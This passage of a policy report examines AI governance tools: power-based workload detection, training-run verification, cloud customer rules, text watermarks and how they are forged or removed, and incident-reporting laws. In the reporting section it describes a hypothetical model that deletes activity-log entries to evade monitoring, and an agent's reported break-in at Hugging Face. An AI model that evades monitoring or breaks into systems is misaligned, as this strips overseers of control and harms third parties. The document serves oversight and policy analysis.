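Measuring the electricity from outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a current probe to a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. A classifier separated training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on AI models it had not seen before. The moment when training updates the weights was especially easy to recognise. An inspector would still have to install the probe and protect it from the operator.

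*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to a single meter for a whole data centre. Its detector looks for the regular rhythm of a large training run among smaller jobs. The power data come from a mathematical model, so the method still needs a trial in a working data centre.

Detailed measurements can reveal more than whether a chip is training. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which the magnetic field around a graphics card's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network it was running. A system called WAVE could identify which family of AI model was answering requests with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, though it slowed the chip more than tenfold. Even one reading a second could show a competitor when a company started a training run, how often it crashed and when it finished. Running the classifier at the data centre and sending out only its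 conclusion would be safer.

### Checking a declared run against saved weights

A total shows how much a developer computed, but not which model the computation produced. To check whether a developer has described its training honestly, an inspector needs evidence from the model itself. Ansari describes a proposal by Shavit for obtaining such evidence, which builds on an earlier method called proof-of-learning.

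1. During training, firmware on the chip regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights.
2. The chip computes a hash of each snapshot and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. The snapshot stays with the operator.
3. The operator later declares the training run, including its code, data and snapshots.
4. The inspector samples some chips and checks that their recorded hashes match the declared snapshots.
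5. The inspector repeats part of the training from one snapshot and checks that it leads to the next.

A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, whereas a common type of hash takes up 32 bytes. The hash proves that nobody has changed the snapshot since the chip recorded it. Only the fifth step tests whether the declared training produced the snapshot.

The inspector does not have to repeat the whole run. With a snapshot every hour, the 116-day example has about 2,800 segments, and repeating ten of them would take less than 0.4 per cent of the original computation. If the operator had faked a fifth of the segments, the chance that ten chosen at random would include at least one fake is

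1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

This assumes that the inspector can recognise a fake. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists recognising fakes as an unsolved problem, because an operator might design code and data to pass a check that repeats only part of the computation.

An operator could also declare one run honestly and hide another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to detect this, called "compute accounting". Inspectors verify enough of a data centre's declared work to show that the remaining chip-hours could not support a forbidden run. If they verified 90 per cent of the chip-hours in the example, a hidden run using the rest could perform only about 10^25 operations at the same efficiency.

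### What the surveys judged buildable

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers six largely separate sources of evidence: security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. It offers a plausible answer to every technical obstacle it identifies, which gives reason for long-term hope. Logs from the chips themselves could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, while engineers could add some external devices to existing chips. States could probably evade both the logs and the devices until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain.

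Scher and Thiergart also thought that most technical methods needed years of work. They thought a state could probably fool a classifier based on measurements such as power use, unless inspectors had temporary access to the code. Rahman and Tajdari's results make classifiers look more promising against a cloud customer, but do not settle what a state could do with its own chips. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one version of the guarantee processor, which would save snapshots of a chip's memory. They estimated that engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In the meantime, physical inspections could often replace the missing technology.

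O'Gara and colleagues thought hardware could support reports on the amount of computation, the training data and the methods used, without giving officials the model's weights. They proposed this as a direction for research and listed tampering and privacy among the unsolved problems.

The surveys broadly agree with Ansari that administrative records and inspections are ready but trustworthy chip-level evidence is not. Ansari adds that the secure computing features on NVIDIA's chips were not yet ready to attest to a training run across thousands of chips.

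A reliable meter might also become less useful over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and developers can improve a model after training by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Ansari therefore expects that regulators will need to test what models can do as well as count operations.

### What cloud companies would have to record

The final text of California's SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to record the identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. They would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep the internet addresses and times of each login or administrative action. Companies would have had to keep records of their compliance for seven years and give them to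 the Attorney General on request.

The bill required too little information about computation, because it did not expressly call for a record of chip-hours or operations. It also went too far by requiring login times, which can show when individual employees work. Cloud companies could still limit the personal information they collected, for example by accepting a corporate contact instead of a named employee.

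The bill's definition of a computing cluster left another gap. The 25,000 chips in the example, each with a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations a second, have a combined maximum of 2.5 × 10^19, a quarter of the minimum for a cluster. A cloud company with no larger cluster would have been exempt from the duty, even though its customer could train a covered model in 116 days.

A federal proposal from January 2024 came closer to requiring a count of operations. According to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), American cloud companies would have 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run if the model could help with cyberattacks. The report would include the estimated number of operations, the expected dates, the type of chip, and the customer's payment details and security practices. The companies would also have to verify foreign customers' identities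 and keep the records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used. American customers with only American owners would be exempt from identification.

AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as proposed but not final. Rescinding the 2023 executive order removed only part of the rule's basis, because the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) also based its notice on a 2021 order that called for rules on identifying foreign cloud customers.

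Another federal rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around export controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or owned by companies based there.

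The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit equals 750 such chips. The rule measures the capacity available to these customers, not the number of operations they perform. Data centre operators will have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, but the rule as Morrison Foerster describes it does not require a meter on the chip.

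### Who could read what

An outsider can't use any of these four records to change how a chip runs, so they are all read-only until someone connects them to an automatic restriction. They differ more in how an outsider gets access and what a thief could gain.

The government can legally order a cloud company's staff to hand over billing records. The company is itself an outsider to its customer, but it needs most of this information to send a bill. The customer may not know when officials have asked for its records, since SB 1047 did not require the company to tell it. A thief with a staff login could learn about many customers at once, but could not use the records to stop their work or read their data.

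A chip that automatically reports a signed total gives the regulator a small amount of direct technical power. The chip's private key is a standing credential, and a thief could use it to report a false total, to hide a training run or make an innocent company look guilty. Like a location key, the chip's key would not decrypt anything. The same applies to a signed workload log, provided only the conclusion leaves the data centre. A live feed of detailed measurements would expose much more, and a single login to the regulator's system might reveal the activity of every reporting company.

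Whether weight snapshots amount to exceptional access depends on who controls them. If the operator keeps them and shares only hashes, an inspector cannot read the model without the operator's help. If a regulator keeps the copies, or holds a key that decrypts them, it has exceptional access in the original sense. One break-in could then expose the models of every developer in the scheme, just as a theft from both of Clipper's escrow agents could have exposed every Clipper telephone. Under either arrangement, the operator could see the mechanism but could not lawfully refuse it if it were mandatory.

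### Call records and call contents

A rule that requires usage totals is much less intrusive than one that requires weight snapshots, even though both might be called "compute monitoring". Usage totals resemble telephone call records, which show who called whom, when and for how long, while weight snapshots are more like recordings of the calls.

Repeated calls to a clinic or a lawyer can reveal very personal information about someone, even without the content of the calls. A company's monthly chip-hours, by contrast, mostly reveal the size of its business, although a total for a single researcher or a small political group could be more sensitive.

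The comparison understates the danger of snapshots. A stolen recording reveals what two people said, but someone who steals a model's final weights can run the model, remove its safeguards or sell it. The boundary between records and contents is also less clear for chips. Detailed power measurements may reveal part of a model's design, whereas the length of a call does not reveal its words. A hash has no equivalent in either category, because it fixes the contents in advance without disclosing them.

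### Whether a proof can protect privacy

Critics of monitoring worry about personal privacy, trade secrets and the concentration of power. Ansari cites several supporters of compute governance who share these concerns, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could increase government surveillance. A record collected to find dangerous training runs could also help an official favour one company over another.

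Supporters reply that the data can stay with the operator, who would disclose only a proof or a hash. This is a strong answer for usage totals. The regulator in the example needs to know only whether a customer has passed a threshold, so it could receive a signed "yes" or "no" instead of the exact figure. It would not need the customer's code, data or weights.

The answer is less complete for training checks. A hash avoids the need for a central store of models, but someone must eventually use the real weights and data to repeat part of the training. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle avoid that. Ansari reports Shavit's view that such proofs take too much computation for training runs of this size. Shavit instead proposes repeating the work on a neutral group of computers that both sides trust. Scher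 and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order", especially between rival states, because each side would have to believe that the other could not copy its model from those computers.

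## Watermarks in AI output

Watermarks identify AI output, whereas meters and location checks report on chips. A watermark stays with a text, picture or recording so that someone who comes across it can find out that AI made it. The European Union, California and China all now require AI companies to mark at least some of their output, though they require different kinds of marks.

### Visible labels and signed metadata

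A visible label, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture, needs no key or detector. Anyone can crop it out or add one to a genuine photograph.

Signed metadata is a record stored inside a file. The software that makes the file records its origin and signs that record together with a hash of the contents, so anyone can later check who issued the record and whether the file has changed. Camera makers and photo editors already use an open standard for this, called C2PA, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The check is close to certain when the metadata is present. But a screenshot doesn't preserve the metadata, and text pasted into an email has no place to store it.

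A statistical watermark is a pattern in the content itself. In text, the pattern is in the model's choices between words that would have worked equally well, so it survives copying and pasting. A detector can give only a probability that the watermark is present.

### How a detector counts words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a widely studied way to leave a pattern in those draws:

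1. The software feeds a secret key and the preceding text into a random-number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green list", which contains a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a "red list" with the rest.
3. The software adds a small number, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token using the adjusted scores, and the process starts again with a new split.

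Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88 per cent of the time. If a red word has a 99.9 per cent probability, the chance of a green alternative rises only from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent. The pattern therefore builds up where the choice of word matters little.

A detector with the key can recreate each split and count the green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the key will use them at roughly the rate γ. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the detector computes

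z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

This measures how far the count is above its expected value, in standard deviations. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step, and a 200-token text contains 140 green tokens:

z = (140 − 100) ÷ √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 40 ÷ 7.07 ≈ 5.7.

Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would score that high. With a threshold of z > 4, a detector would wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. The same proportion of green tokens is much weaker evidence in a short text. A 20-token text with 14 green tokens has a z of only 1.8, and about one in 17 unmarked texts of that length would have at least 14.

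### SynthID and its results

Adding δ makes some words more likely than they are under the model's own probabilities, so *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) classes the green list as a "biased" watermark. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text avoids this bias by choosing each token through a small tournament. The model draws several candidates from its normal probabilities, and the key and the preceding words determine which one wins.

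Take a single round with two candidates. The model would normally write "overcast" 60 per cent of the time and "grey" 40 per cent. The software draws twice, and the key gives each word a score of 0 or 1. If only "grey" scores 1, it wins whenever the software draws it at least once, which happens 64 per cent of the time. If only "overcast" scores 1, "grey" wins only when both draws produce it, or 16 per cent of the time. When the scores are equal, "grey" keeps its 40 per cent. The four combinations are equally likely, so the average is

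(64 + 16 + 40 + 40) ÷ 4 = 40 per cent.

Across many contexts, the model uses each word as often as it would without the watermark, but a detector with the key can identify the watermark because the chosen words score 1 more often than they would by chance.

Google has used SynthID to watermark text from Gemini since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. Anthropic reports that Google served a watermarked model to part of its Gemini traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. This is good evidence against the complaint that watermarks make AI writing worse, at least for ordinary answers. But Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking,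 conceded that quality suffers in very short texts (Euractiv, cited in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

A positive result shows only that the model probably chose many of the words. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press officer who uses Claude to clean up or translate a human draft could add an AI watermark to it. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's word choices to detect, but concedes that a translation can carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. A school or employer that treated a positive result as proof of AI authorship would therefore wrong some people who wrote the original themselves.

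Outsiders have difficulty even establishing that a watermark exists. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked Claude models to write a number and then choose one of four words, to see whether the number influenced the choice, as it would with a keyed watermark. Ten versions of a published test found no such effect in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test found a shift in Fable's choices but none in two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. However, Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, more often for some numbers than others, so the result was inconclusive under rules fixed in advance. After Anthropic watermarked the other two models, one of them showed a shift of the same size, which supports the watermark as the explanation, but an unmarked open model also showed a shift as large.

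### The European Union's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, video or audio to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems new to the market. A July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), gave older systems until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, 2026). That grace period has ended, and providers that do not comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

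The Act does not specify a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, provides that detail. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

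Signatories normally apply both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) needs none. Signatories must also offer a detector, usually free of charge. They may restrict the plain-text detector to verified experts, including regulators, police, journalists and researchers, because its results are less reliable.

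People who use AI systems professionally have a separate duty to label some output visibly. They must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

### California and China

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it from January to 2 August 2026, when it took effect. In that form it covered images, video and audio but not text, according to the National Law Review. Providers with more than a million monthly users had to put a hidden disclosure in their systems' output, let users add a visible label, and supply a free tool for checking content. Each violation costs $5,000, and each day counts as a new violation.

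The legislature changed the law again within weeks. SB 1000, enacted on 30 September and effective immediately, removed the million-user threshold and rewrote the duties on detection, provenance data (records of where content came from) and licensees, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A small company with a publicly available image generator may now have the same duties as Google.

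The 2025 bill also set later dates for other companies. From January 2027, large online platforms must check what people post for standard provenance data and show users what they find, and they must not knowingly remove that data. Websites that host models for download may not knowingly offer models that omit the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must include a hidden disclosure that is on by default and that users can turn off.

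China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on text, pictures and sound, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The hidden label gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The Measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them. Online platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and warn readers about material that is, or appears to be, AI-generated. A user may ask for output without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

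### What each kind of mark lets an outsider do

The table compares a mark that anyone can check, such as a visible label or signed metadata, with a watermark detectable only with a secret key and a mark that encodes the user's account.

| Question | Mark anyone can check | Watermark with a secret key | Mark that encodes an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider read or control the system? | No, it learns only that AI made the content | No, it learns only that AI probably helped make the content | No, but it may learn who made the content |
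| Does it work without the operator acting? | Yes | Only for someone who holds the key | Only for someone who can decode the mark, and a name also requires the account list |
| Is there a standing credential? | None for a label, a signing key for metadata | The watermark key | The decoding key and the account list |
| How many systems does one credential reach? | All files signed with the key | All text marked with the key | Potentially every user |
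| Can the operator see, refuse or remove it? | It can see it, but may not lawfully refuse | The same | The same, though users may not know the mark is there |

A watermark that only identifies content as AI-generated is not exceptional access in either sense, even when the law requires it. It gives nobody a way into the model or into private text. A person must already have a document to check it for the mark, which is read-only and discloses a single fact about content that someone has already shared.

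Users have less say than operators over whether a model's output is watermarked. Anthropic's imperceptible watermark applies worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit it to Europe. But someone who runs an open-weights model can leave out the version of SynthID that Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* announced, because separate software applies that watermark while the model generates text.

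Detecting a watermark can expose more information than the watermark itself. *DHMark* (2026) notes that a private detector may reveal the text being checked, since the person checking it has to send it to the provider. A journalist might hesitate to upload a leaked memo, for example. Under the EU code, signatories are to delete submitted text immediately after the check and not use it for other purposes. The code also allows, but does not require, them to log their systems' output as an extra means of detection. Such a log would contain users' private text, which a break-in could expose, whereas a stolen watermark key could not reveal that text. The code gives users control over what the provider stores and does not require providers to record prompts.

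### What a thief could do with a watermark key

SynthID and green-list watermarks use the same key to create and detect the mark. Someone who stole the key could therefore write a defamatory article and make it test positive as the provider's work. The thief could also check exactly how much of the mark remained in a text, which would make removal easier. The key would not decrypt a conversation, reveal the model's weights or stop a server. Of the harms that critics of key escrow described, only forgery applies to watermarks, and a forged watermark would not let the thief control a machine.

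If courts or universities came to trust a detector, a forged watermark could discredit an honest witness or student. An attacker may not need to steal anything to forge one. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* notes that attackers can work out some watermarks from the marked output well enough to remove or imitate them.

Replacing a stolen watermark key protects only new text. The provider must keep using the old key to recognise older text, but it can no longer tell its own old output from forgeries unless other evidence shows that a text existed before the theft. The EU code worsens this problem by requiring any replacement detector to recognise content that the provider marked earlier, so watermark keys are likely to stay in use for many years.

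One provision of the code resembles escrow. If a provider closes down or withdraws its own detector without replacing it, it must make the detector available to the authorities, under confidentiality and security safeguards. A working detector contains the key or has access to it, so a regulator could end up holding several companies' keys. It could use them to forge marks, but not to read anything it did not already have. The authorities need no copy while a company is still operating. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that regulators, police and other eligible bodies can apply to use its detector, which is in private preview.

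### Detectors that anyone can run

With a public detector, people wouldn't have to trust the provider with their documents, but if the detector contained the secret key, anyone could use it to forge the mark. Public-key signatures avoid that conflict, because the key that checks a signature can't create one. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hid a signature in the text itself. The software generates and discards short stretches of text until one encodes the next piece of the signature. They proved that nobody can forge the mark without the private key or distinguish the text from ordinary output without the public key.

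If each four-word stretch carried one bit, a 512-bit signature would fill about 2,000 words. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, object that such methods either work only if a passage of the text survives unbroken or are impractical where the model has little choice of words. They conclude that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. In *DHMark*, which also aims at public verification, a positive result shows only that the text contains evidence the issuer authorised, and the rest of the document may have changed.

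Milis and colleagues, most of them at Meta, also measured how much a public detector for ordinary watermarks would help an attacker. In tests on four watermarks without the defence the team proposed, forgery succeeded at most 0.4 per cent of the time with no detector and at most 1.1 per cent with one that answered only yes or no. When the detector gave a score for every token, forgery succeeded up to 79 per cent of the time. Attackers could already remove most of the watermarks without a detector by rewording the whole text, and a yes-or-no answer raised their success rate by only a few percentage points.

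One defence against forged watermarks uses two keys. The software randomly picks one of the keys to choose each token, and the provider publishes only one of them. A forger can raise the score under the public key but can't see the private one. In genuine text the two scores should be about equal, so a large gap suggests tampering. The researchers' strongest forgery passed the basic test on almost every text, but comparing the two scores caught most of the forgeries.

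The price is a weaker public signal. In the green-list example, 70 per cent of the tokens were green. If each key governed half of the 200 tokens, each would have 70 green tokens in its own half and, by chance, about 50 in the other:

z = (120 − 100) ÷ 7.07 ≈ 2.8.

That is below the threshold of 4, which the public detector would reach only after about 400 tokens. With a single key, about 100 tokens would be enough. A provider could use this arrangement for long articles, but it would not give the public a useful check on a short post.

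### Marks that identify users

A watermark can identify both a text as AI output and the account that generated it. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) studies watermarks for systems with many users. The simplest approach is to give each account its own key and trace a text by trying every key until one fits.

Matching a text to an account needs much stronger evidence than detecting a plain mark. With a million accounts and a threshold of z > 4, about 30 innocent accounts would match any given text by chance. To bring the risk of a false match back to 3 in 100,000, the threshold would have to rise to about 6.6. In a 200-token text that means 147 green tokens, so the earlier example, with 140, would no longer count as a match.

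A watermark unique to each user would let anyone who could decode it trace an anonymous text to an account, much as police could use the identifier in the field Clipper attached to each call to learn which telephone the call came from. It would not give access to the user's other conversations. It would harm anonymity even if the key stayed secure, because the provider or a government with a court order could use the mark as intended. Someone who stole the key and the account list could also identify users, or frame someone by forging that person's mark.

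Tracing could help the police find a person who generates abusive images of a neighbour, or show that a thousand apparently independent posts came from one account. But the same mark would identify a whistleblower who used AI to polish a complaint, or a dissident who used it to translate a leaflet. Providers that keep conversation logs can already trace some of these texts by searching for matching output. A mark would let them trace every text long enough to test, even after they had deleted the logs.

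A mark can identify someone without containing a name. An arbitrary number is enough if the provider keeps a table that links numbers to accounts, and a precise time may be enough if the provider logs when each request arrived. As enacted in 2024, California's law required the hidden disclosure to include a time, a date and a unique identifier where feasible. It also told providers' detection tools to withhold personal provenance data, which includes device or service details that could reasonably point to a particular user. That keeps the information from others who check the file, but does not stop the provider from looking up the identifier in its own records.

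The EU code encourages signatories to record the provider's name and a timestamp, and to leave out privacy-sensitive information. China's rules are the easiest to use for tracing. The Measures do not require the content number in the hidden label to encode the user's identity, but the number could lead back to an account, and separate Chinese rules in force since 2023 require providers to verify the real identity of people who publish through such AI services.

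Anthropic says that its watermark and key contain nothing about the user, organisation or conversation, but users can't check this. Desyatirikov had trouble confirming from outside that a watermark was there, and finding out whether it also carried an account number would probably be harder. An auditor with access to the key and the marking software could check, but the EU code does not require providers to commission such an audit.

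## Duties to report incidents and disclose documents

Under a reporting duty, a company writes a document and either publishes it or sends it to an authority. The duty puts nothing into a chip, a model or its output.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a developer to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. An incident could have qualified without harming anyone. For example, the theft of a model's weights would have counted if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The Attorney General could also have asked for the developer's unredacted safety protocol. Later laws kept the duty to report but changed the trigger, the deadline and the recipient.

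### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
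- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the California Legislature exempted these reports from public records requests. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal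 government. The largest developers must also send the office a summary every three months of the risks from their internal use of their models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its triggers closely follow California's. In the version signed in December 2025, the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. If so, a slow internal investigation could delay the deadline. SB 1047's "reasonable belief" test was better at preventing such delays. Reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which may accept compliance with federal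 reporting rules instead, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets deadlines that depend on the harm. A provider that signs the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until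 it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The duty has applied since August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market at that point have until August 2027 to comply.

The table adds the federal FRONTIER Act, a bill that could replace the state duties.

| Law or bill | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 72 hours | California Attorney General | Exempt from public records requests | Vetoed in 2024 |
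| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services, or police and similar authorities in the urgent case | Exempt from public records requests | In force |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Department of Financial Services | State law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that would endanger computer security | In force from January 2027 |
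| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and delete data they no longer need | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Commerce Department, or police in the urgent case | Only staff who need to know may see reports | Proposed |

### From discovery to a filed report

Suppose that on 1 March engineers at a Californian developer discover that a model has been deleting entries from its activity log during ordinary coding work, so that the company's monitoring software would miss some of its actions. They cut off the model's access and save the remaining records. The model deceived its developer outside a test, but to meet the legal definition of an incident, its behaviour must also have shown a "materially increased catastrophic risk". If safety staff and lawyers decide that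 it did, the company has until 16 March to report.

According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A few sentences would be enough, and the company need not attach the log or let anyone examine the model. The company chooses what description to give the Office of Emergency Services, which receives no account, key or connection that would let it look further.

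This arrangement is weak because the company may leave out something important or decide that nothing reportable happened. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and members of the public can file reports too, so an employee could contradict the company's account. But officials can't ask about an incident they don't know about. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, says that California still needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

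SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent in July 2026, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The injury requirement is a likely reason, because a loss of control that only damages computers doesn't meet it. New York's final law has the same requirement. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

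California could still investigate by other means. Its Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). He then sued the company in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). A subpoena can cover logs and emails that a short report leaves out, but OpenAI's staff still have to find them and hand them over.

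Published documents also let outsiders check on a company without access to its systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including of the danger of losing control of a model, and had not done so for its newest models. To make that accusation, the group needed only OpenAI's commitments and a list of what it had published, not access to a model. The Attorney General, and perhaps a court, would have to decide whether the omission broke the law.

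### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill was referred to two House committees that day, which is the last action LegiScan lists (*US HB9925*, 2026). One co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But by 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

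The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the injury requirement for both stolen weights and loss of control. It would therefore probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours. (The AI Kill Switch Act would add a 15-day report of its own.)

The bill that would create this broader federal duty would also stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether this covers SB 53, which is already in force. The sponsors' intention is clearer, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years,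 according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill sets no end date. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers over violations.

The bill also connects reporting to a power to restrict models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, during which a court could hear only constitutional challenges to it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. An incident report might prompt an order, but the Secretary would still have to decide to issue it, and the developer's staff would have to carry it out. Under the test, the reports remain read-only, and the restriction counts as power by legal order.

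### Auditors and licensed verifiers

Auditors see far more than the officials who receive incident reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the company followed its safety framework, and could see unredacted documents, interview staff and examine systems. But the company could require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict "note-taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". An auditor working under those rules would leave with knowledge and a report, and would need the company's cooperation to regain access.

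The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the safety measures were adequate, report at least every six months and carry out "ongoing monitoring". This comes closer to exceptional access. According to the sponsors' summary, verifiers would have access "at any time", but the bill provides for access "upon request". A verifier with a permanent login to the company's systems would hold a standing credential and could look without anyone's help, while one that had to ask would need the company to grant access each time.

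A verifier might well ask for a permanent login to do continuous monitoring efficiently, though the bill doesn't require one. A verifier with several clients might then hold logins to several leading AI companies, and a thief who broke into the verifier could use them all. Read-only logins would prevent the thief from changing a model, but the thief could still read whatever the verifier could.

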